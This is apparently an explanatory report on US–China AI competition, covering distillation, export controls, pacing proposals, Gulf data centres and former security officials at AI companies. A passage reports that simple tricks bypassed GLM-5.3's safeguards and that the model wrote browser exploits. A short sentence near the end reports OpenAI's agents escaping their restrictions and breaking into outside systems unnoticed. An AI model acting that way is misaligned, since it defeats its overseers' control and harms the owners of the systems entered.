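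China's government rejected the accusations within days. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies have distilled Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States punished Chinese companies. The ministry has a point, since the American agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful. They object to companies disguising themselves to get around a supplier's terms of use, which is hard to punish because breaking those terms isn't necessarily a crime. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight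 Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) had doubted in May that Washington's plans would worry China's laboratories much.

Distillation is much more useful for following the leading developers than for overtaking them. It can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

Stealing the weights of the best American model would close the gap at once, although the thief would still lack the knowledge needed to build the next one. Spies can also target that knowledge. In 2024, the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, including some about the company's AI chips and data centres, while secretly working with Chinese companies.

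Developers also give their advantages away by publishing, which helps criminals as well as governments. In September 2026, five months after Mythos was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple tricks got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch then gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each one repaired and wrote working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This weakens the case that a lead in hacking favours defenders, because publishing a fix can now show attackers which flaw to exploit. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had concluded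 by June that nobody could confine such abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

### Does a lead become power?

A country doesn't get stronger just because one of its companies has the highest score on an index. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this at length in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which compares two explanations of how new technology changes the balance of power between countries. The more familiar explanation is that a country rises by inventing and dominating a new industry and living off the profits. Ding thinks the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. In his view, those gains go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, a process that takes decades.

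Ding tests this against history. Germany led the world's chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through American factories, and to an education system that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it made better memory chips and consumer electronics. But American companies used computers across more of the economy, and Japan never caught up.

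If AI works like electricity, a three-month lead at the frontier matters much less than whether hospitals, factories and ministries use AI well. This is encouraging for the United States, because Ding thinks China has been much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. But China is trying to fix this with its AI+ Initiative.

Ding's evidence is about slow changes in economic power, however, so his argument applies less well to sudden military advantages, especially in hacking. A spy agency with a model that finds unknown software flaws can use them without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies if it can do some of the installing and training itself.

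American companies are spreading AI through the economy partly by using Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated this and published their findings on 20 November 2026. Their verdict is the title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

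IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

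The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment American carriers kept buying after Congress had called it a threat. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), removing that equipment took years and cost billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly right, because Alibaba can't switch off the copies of its open-weight model that Airbnb has downloaded. The committees also accept that running those copies in the United States greatly reduces the risk of customers' data reaching China. But a model could still contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't catch, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models once American companies had built products around them.

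By Ding's standard, Airbnb is doing what makes a country richer when it puts a good technology to use, wherever that technology came from. It would add nothing to American power by insisting on American models and paying more for them. The chairmen's worry makes more sense for power grids and defence contractors, where a hidden flaw could do serious damage.

Which country leads depends on the kind of model. The committees found that no American open-weight model, the kind a company can download and adapt, matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, but Raschka put it 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi. By that measure, China is about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

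### The case against racing

Some critics argue that trying to win the AI race makes the country less safe. The best reason to race is the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give the first country to build it lasting military dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the greater this advantage would be, the more dangerous the race becomes. China would have good reason to fear an American victory and might start a war to prevent one. American developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of what they had built. If they did keep control, a few officials or executives would hold power that courts and elections might not be able to check.

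People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that it is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back but only if they can count on each other. A little algebra shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *a* be the value to the United States if both countries hold back, *b* if it races alone, *c* if both race and *d* if only China races. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Provided that *a* is greater than *b* and *c* is greater than *d*, holding back is the better choice when

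*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

In a made-up example, the outcome is worth 10 to the United States if both countries hold back, 6 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only China races. The United States should then hold back if it thinks the probability that China will too is more than one-third. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 6, the threshold rises to two-thirds. If it is worth more than 10, the United States should race even if it is certain that China will hold back.

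The case for racing therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than nobody winning. Someone who expects the winner to control superintelligence and use it well will put *b* above *a* and want to race. Someone who thinks the winner will probably lose control of it will do the opposite. Inspections and other ways of checking on China can raise *p*, but they can't settle this disagreement.

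*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Two months earlier, Wang had run a newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win the AI war, but the paper argued that rushing to build superintelligence would provoke sabotage. A country that saw a rival close to permanent dominance would have little to lose by interfering. It could start by spying, then use cyberattacks to ruin the rival's training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, the paper argued, neither can safely try for a monopoly. It called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

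The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but China would have to pick out a dangerous training run from the many large ones that American companies start, and decide that it had gone too far. A cyberattack might delay the developers by only a few weeks if they had backup copies. Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons, so China's threat to do it may not be believable. If the threat is believable, the "decisive and enduring" advantage that Trump set as a goal in NSPM-11 may be out of reach, because approaching an advantage that large would provoke an attack.

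Both papers assume that China is racing or would start if it felt threatened. The evidence about its intentions is mixed. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. That fits the AI+ Initiative's emphasis on industry. According to 佘, Chinese developers released mainly fast, cheap models from late July until Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, but they may have done so because they lacked the chips for anything larger. The House committees believe that publishing model weights is a state strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

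A country that follows the leader closely can look much like one that is trying to win. Observers can tell them apart only if the leader slows down, because a follower that depends on copying will slow down too, while a determined rival will overtake the leader.

### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of racing answer the safety objection by arguing that only a country that is ahead has time to test its models and repair its defences without falling behind. Mythos is the best example so far. Anthropic and its partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Defenders still have to fix the flaws, but learning about them first gives them at least a chance to do so in time.

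How much a lead can improve safety depends on its length. Two delays were under discussion in late 2026: a 30-day government review before a company releases a model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The percentages below show how much of the lead each delay would use up, based on a lead of 93 days in general ability and a rounded 200 days in hacking. This first estimate assumes that the leader makes no progress during a delay and the rival carries on as before.

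| Delay | General ability (93 days) | Hacking (about 200 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 32% | 15% |
| 60-day wait | 65% | 30% |
| 90-day wait | 97% | 45% |
| Review, then 60-day wait | 97% | 45% |
| Review, then 90-day wait | 129% | 60% |

On these assumptions, a review followed by a 90-day wait would leave the United States 27 days behind in general ability. If the gap is measured from the day Kimi K3.1 Pro first reached customers, it is 52 days, and even a 60-day wait would be too long to keep the lead. In hacking, the United States could complete the review and the wait and still be about 80 days ahead.

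The assumptions are too pessimistic, however, because a delay rarely stops all progress. During a government review, the company can keep training its next model, so it loses 30 days of sales and public use but perhaps no research time. Waiting to use a new model for research slows progress more, but researchers still have the old model. If the new one would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets later models back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a 90-day wait, the setback is 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it raises the speed tenfold. The same wait therefore causes a longer setback as models become more powerful, which is also when the reasons for caution get stronger.

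Copying further reduces the lead lost to a review, because nobody outside a company can distil a model that the company hasn't released. If a fraction *f* of Chinese progress comes from copying new American models, a 30-day delay in release also holds the Chinese companies back by about 30*f* days. The United States then loses 12 days of its lead if *f* is 0.6, which would fit the American official's view that distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, and about 23 days if *f* is 0.25. American officials who attribute Chinese progress mostly to distillation should therefore worry less about losing the lead to a review than those who credit Chinese engineers.

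A net loss of 30 days may be acceptable once, but if each new generation of models costs the leader 30 days and the rival nothing, a 93-day lead is nearly gone after three generations. To keep the lead, American companies would have to gain back 30 days each time, for example by using their larger supply of chips. If the lead were 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes, a 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter of it. This helps explain how Amodei can call for tighter chip controls and a slower pace in the same year, since the controls are meant to lengthen the lead that waiting would use up.

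No single American company has three months to spare, though. Mantell and Stewart list five American models that scored between 166 and 169 on Epoch's general index in October. If 8 points correspond to about four months, the 3 points between those models correspond to about six weeks. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind its American competitors long before Moonshot became a concern. The companies can use the country's lead for safety only if they all wait together.

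### The 2026 proposals to slow down

That problem led some of the companies to ask for rules. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

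Amodei set out the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. The plan also includes the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

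On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

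A wait under Amodei's plan would use up at most 90 days of the American lead, because it ends then whether or not anyone has learned anything. OpenAI's limit on ability would end only when the safeguards are ready, which could take a month or five years. If the limit outlasts the lead, Chinese companies will catch up, and they will then either accept the same limit or move ahead. OpenAI's plan therefore depends much more on an agreement with China. But it makes developers solve the safety problem before they go on, while a company under Amodei's plan could in principle let the 90 days pass without solving it, unless the government stepped in.

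Limiting ability also requires a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

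Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure. But he thought perplexity missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards high-scoring answers. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

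David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Parts of the plan fit that description, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a startup may not be able to. The wait fits it less well, since it would apply to companies with a much stronger model than before, and in late 2026 those were mostly the companies asking for it.

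Foreign competition also makes regulatory capture harder. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and an American law on training wouldn't slow Moonshot down. An incumbent that used such a law to keep out American startups would still face Moonshot and Alibaba, as long as American customers could still use Chinese models. Garbarino and Moolenaar want to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress barred them from the whole American market and also adopted Amodei's rules, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

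## Does the training have to happen on American soil?

A law that made developers wait or let inspectors in would be easiest to enforce at data centres in the United States, because American officials can enter those without asking another government. People who want training kept at home also worry that spies could steal a model more easily abroad, and that a foreign government or its enemies could shut down the machines.

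Most of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of it has gone there since 2022, but that figure includes chips that run models as well as chips that train them, so it is only a rough guide to where frontier training happens. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, a single data centre under construction should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips by the end of 2028. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

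In guidance on a 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, secure its software, or use its computing power. You therefore can't tell who can stop a training run or copy the resulting model just from knowing which country the data centre is in.

### Four places to train a model

| Arrangement | Who can inspect | Who can switch off or seize the chips | Who could steal the weights | Whose law applies |
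|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company in the US | The company; US officials with its consent or legal authority | The company, the chips' owner, US authorities | Insiders, hackers | American |
| American company in the Gulf | The company and the host; US officials if the host agrees | The company, the operator, the host government | Insiders, hackers, the host's security services | The host's, plus American law on the company and the chips |
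| Chinese company renting chips in a third country | The operator and the host government | The operator and the host government | Insiders, hackers, the operator, the host's security services | The host's and China's, plus American export controls on the chips |
| Allied country's company at home | The company and its own government | The company and its own government | Insiders, hackers | The ally's, plus American export controls on the chips |

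The United States has the most power over AI training when an American company does it at home, but a data centre's location in Texas doesn't give officials a general right to examine what happens inside it. Congress would have to create that right, as Amodei has proposed. It could also require an American company training in Abu Dhabi to allow the same examination, since the company's executives and bank accounts would still be in the United States. The added advantage of American soil is that the government can physically guard the building, search it with a warrant and remove the chips.

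In the Gulf, an American company can encrypt its weights, delete them remotely and refuse to send new ones, but it can't get its chips back if the host decides to keep them. The host also has guards and technicians in the building, and people with physical access to a machine have more ways to attack it than people who can only reach it over a network.

War is the other danger there. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data centre in which OpenAI is a partner. The video showed a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near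 an air base that hosts American troops.

These attacks are the best evidence that location matters to security. But they are evidence only against building in the Gulf, since a data centre in Ireland would have been as far out of Iran's reach as one in Ohio.

When a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country, the worry is who gets the computing power. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to a line of Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese ones. Washington can threaten to cut off a Thai data centre operator's supply of new chips, though it can't send inspectors in uninvited. The weights at risk of theft in this case are Chinese, and a thief would gain little by stealing them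 because Moonshot publishes its weights.

The operator of a rented chip can end the contract and keep the machine. From an American point of view, that makes a chip that a Chinese company rents in Bangkok safer than one it owns in Shanghai. American rules haven't always reflected this. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. On paper, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s at home than abroad.

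Washington has the least say over a French company, such as Mistral, that trains in France. It can refuse to license future chips, but it can't order the company to delay a model or deny it to a customer. Yet the weights are about as safe from China in France as they would be in the United States, provided the company's security is equally good. An American official who objects to this arrangement is worried about leadership or control, and moving the data centre to Virginia would do little for American leadership.

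### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to decide where frontier AI could be trained and stored was a Biden administration rule from January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally get the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The strict existing limits on China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed in place. Every other country got an allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027, and companies there could get more by accepting security measures.

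The rule also created the first export control on model weights, which covered the most advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. It controlled where the weights were held, but customers abroad could still use any model through an app or an API.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a general authorisation that would have let large cloud companies build data centres in many countries. An American company using it would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. This was the closest the government came to writing the location claim into law.

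Even so, the officials who wrote the rule didn't fully accept that claim. They argued that sending advanced models or chips abroad always raises the risk of theft, even to an ally with good export controls. But they also concluded that American developers "may need to build large clusters" of chips abroad to keep the country's lead. Power and land are scarce at home, and foreign customers get faster answers from a nearby data centre. A company that could build only in the United States might end up with fewer chips, which would weaken that lead.

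The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to a later rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the uncertainty that followed because nobody had formally repealed the old rule. The Commerce Department removed most of the old rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

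### Building at home and in the Gulf

The government has also tried to attract data centres instead of restricting them. In January 2025, Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find federal land for large AI data centres. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that offered faster permits and financial support to data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. This approach fits the argument for training on American soil better than a ban does, because it brings computing power to the United States without reducing what American companies can build elsewhere. However, taxpayers and neighbouring electricity users may bear some of the cost.

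At the same time, Trump was promoting a very large site abroad. On 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to start complying with Biden's rule, he was in Abu Dhabi for the launch of a joint AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned campus with five gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and both governments promised to check who the customers were.

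The department presented the campus mainly as a place to run models for the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles. But a data centre that can run models for that many people could also train models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has talked about connecting every UAE government agency to the most advanced models. The host state is also close to the machines, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

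In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, import AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments in America. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, the UAE became the first Arab country in the group that the United States trusts most with its exports.

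Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argued that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. Help against Iran is a real benefit, but it is unrelated to the security of the chips. A licence requirement would have let Washington attach conditions to each shipment.

Only a small part of the planned campus exists so far. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that a G42 company has finished two buildings and begun commissioning them. They will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned five gigawatts. The rest may be built differently. After the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials considered spreading the data centres across the country, putting some underground and defending them with missile interceptors. G42 maintained that work was going as planned.

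### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the government wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

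Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings that work as one system.

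That is a tiny fraction of what frontier training uses. The planned data centre in New Mexico would be thousands of times larger. The rule therefore also applies to data centres that run models for a Chinese company's customers or train much smaller models.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences for the chips, because the government thinks companies there may pass them on to China. American-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt as long as they meet reporting requirements. In this respect the rule depends more on who owns the data centre than on where it is.

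Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute. The public can comment until 19 January. Enforcement will also depend on knowing who the real customer is, which isn't always obvious. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba.

The rule may still slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already helped delay it, and the new rule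 could push it into 2027.

If Moonshot released models every 12 months instead of every six, the American lead would grow but wouldn't necessarily double. The average gap would grow by three months if each new model were still as close to the frontier on its release day as before. If Moonshot instead needed 12 months to make the progress it used to make in six, it would fall another six months behind every year. Less computing power makes the second outcome plausible, but companies can also adapt. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches others three or four times the size.

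### What if someone copies the weights?

Protecting the laboratories and their networks, a job in which the intelligence agencies take part, probably matters more than the country where a model is trained. A model is a set of files, and the Diffusion Rule notes that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". A hacker doesn't have to be near the data centre, and an insider can work in California, as the former Google engineer charged in 2024 did. Training a model in the United States also doesn't keep its weights there. A company that trains in Texas and serves European customers from Frankfurt has a copy in Frankfurt.

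The usual reply is that stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. Suppose each running copy of a model needs 16 chips. A thief with 760 chips can run 47 copies, while a company with 100,000 can run 6,250. The thief also has only one model, which will become outdated, and would need far more chips to train a successor. This is a good reply if the fear is that China will use an American model throughout its economy or put millions of copies to work on research.

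Export controls on chips are a poor defense against hacking with stolen model weights. When Epoch had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on Firefox, each cost about $1,000. At late November's price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300 chip, that would pay for about 139 hours on a single chip. No export control can keep so little computing power from a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights of a model like Mythos.

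The reply also gives little reason to keep training on American soil. It shows why the United States might want to keep chips away from China, but putting them in Norway or Japan would do that too.

### The people who train the models

A government that wanted to keep frontier training strictly American might restrict the nationality of the people working on it as well as its location. This is plausible, since a 2026 order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

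Such a rule would exclude many of the researchers who work in the United States. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth of them, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so nearly two-thirds had taken it abroad. The figures cover universities as well as companies, and a first degree doesn't establish birthplace or citizenship, so they only approximate the share of foreign researchers at the laboratories.

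The number of people affected by a nationality rule would depend on how the government wrote it. Existing deemed-export law treats permanent residents much like citizens, so it mainly affects people on temporary visas. A rule requiring citizenship would affect many more people. Some of the researchers it excluded would take what they know to laboratories in other countries, including China.

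## What do former national security officials do at AI companies?

Retired General Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stopped running the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He had led both since 2018, first under Trump and then under Biden, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Many other officials have since taken jobs with AI companies, and a few technology executives have moved into government. Some of the former officials can vote on company decisions, while others only give advice.

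### Nakasone and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI (2024) said in its announcement that Nakasone would help it protect training computers, weights and customers' data from hackers, and learn how AI might detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The first task fits his NSA background well. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* and praised his realism about China. The board seat is part-time. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists three other roles he holds there, including founding director of its national defence institute.

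Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents about mass surveillance in 2013, attacked the appointment the next day. He called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*). Responsible Statecraft objected in *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* that the company was using worries about AI safety to push the appointment through.

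Snowden's fear had some basis. People tell ChatGPT private things, and in December 2023 Nakasone had confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought commercial records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the content of that traffic. But Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone would pass users' conversations to his old agency. The government also has easier ways to get them, since surveillance law lets it compel American companies to hand over some data.

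Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, with Altman as a member, the committee had little power beyond making recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It now reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before a release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

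Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes further and says that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The difference matters if the committee does nothing, because OpenAI could then release a model if the committee only has the power to halt releases, but not if it has to approve each one.

Nakasone was still a director and a member of the committee in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. His work is hard to judge because he has only one vote on the committee and OpenAI doesn't publish how members vote. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. By September, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents.

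### Who else has moved?

A director votes on a company's biggest decisions and can help dismiss its chief executive. The trustees in the table below choose some of a company's directors but don't run the company. Advisers have only the influence executives give them. Employees answer to a manager, although senior employees may run large teams.

| Kind of post | Person | Earlier government work | Post at the company |
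|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Keith Alexander | Director of the NSA | Amazon board, 2020 |
| Director | Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic board, February 2026 |
| Director of the controlling nonprofit | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 |
| Trustee | Richard Fontaine | State Department and National Security Council | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, June 2025 |
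| Adviser | David Cohen, Patrick Shanahan and others | Deputy director of the CIA; acting defence secretary | Anthropic's national security advisory council, August 2025 |
| Adviser | Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation, November 2026 |
| Employee | Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | Head of an OpenAI policy team, 2026 |
| Employee | Anna Makanju | Pentagon and National Security Council | Head of the OpenAI Foundation's work with nonprofits, April 2026 |
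| Employee | Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | National security policy at Anthropic, 2025 |
| Employee | Josh Marcuse | Executive director of the Defense Innovation Board | Google's public sector business, 2020 |
| Employee | Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser | President and vice chairman of Meta, January 2026 |
| Employee | Lisa Monaco | White House homeland security adviser; deputy attorney general | President of global affairs at Microsoft, 2025 |
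| Employee | Terrence O'Shaughnessy | Head of US Northern Command | Executive at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 |

Not all former officials at AI companies work on security. Makanju, for example, helps charities use AI. Some former officials aren't American. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, advises Anthropic.

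Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Fontaine, a trustee who runs a Washington think tank on national security, therefore has more formal power than the better-known people on Anthropic's advisory council. The council includes former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber. Its members advise Anthropic on its work for the US government and allies, but the company doesn't have to follow their advice.

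### Dan Driscoll

Driscoll left the Pentagon in September 2026, after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Two months later, OpenAI created a job for him. He advises the company and its partners on how AI can strengthen national security, especially among American allies, and explains to OpenAI's teams what military and security organisations need.

Gwanhoo Lee of American University describes OpenAI's hiring of Driscoll, the former Army secretary, as part of the company's effort to build relationships with government agencies and do more business with them (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). As secretary, Driscoll had pushed for cheap drones and for buying commercial software instead of having it custom-built. The software policy benefits OpenAI and all its competitors, and nothing public suggests that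 Driscoll adopted it with OpenAI in mind.

*OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) connects the job to Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that helps allies defend their networks. OpenAI has opened Daybreak to Ukraine and pitched it to American utilities. Driscoll, who helped arrange talks over the war in Ukraine, could be very useful to Daybreak because he understands what a defence ministry needs and its ministers will answer his calls.

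### Paul Christiano's two jobs

Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. In 2024, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. He had helped oversee Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and gave up that role when he joined the government.

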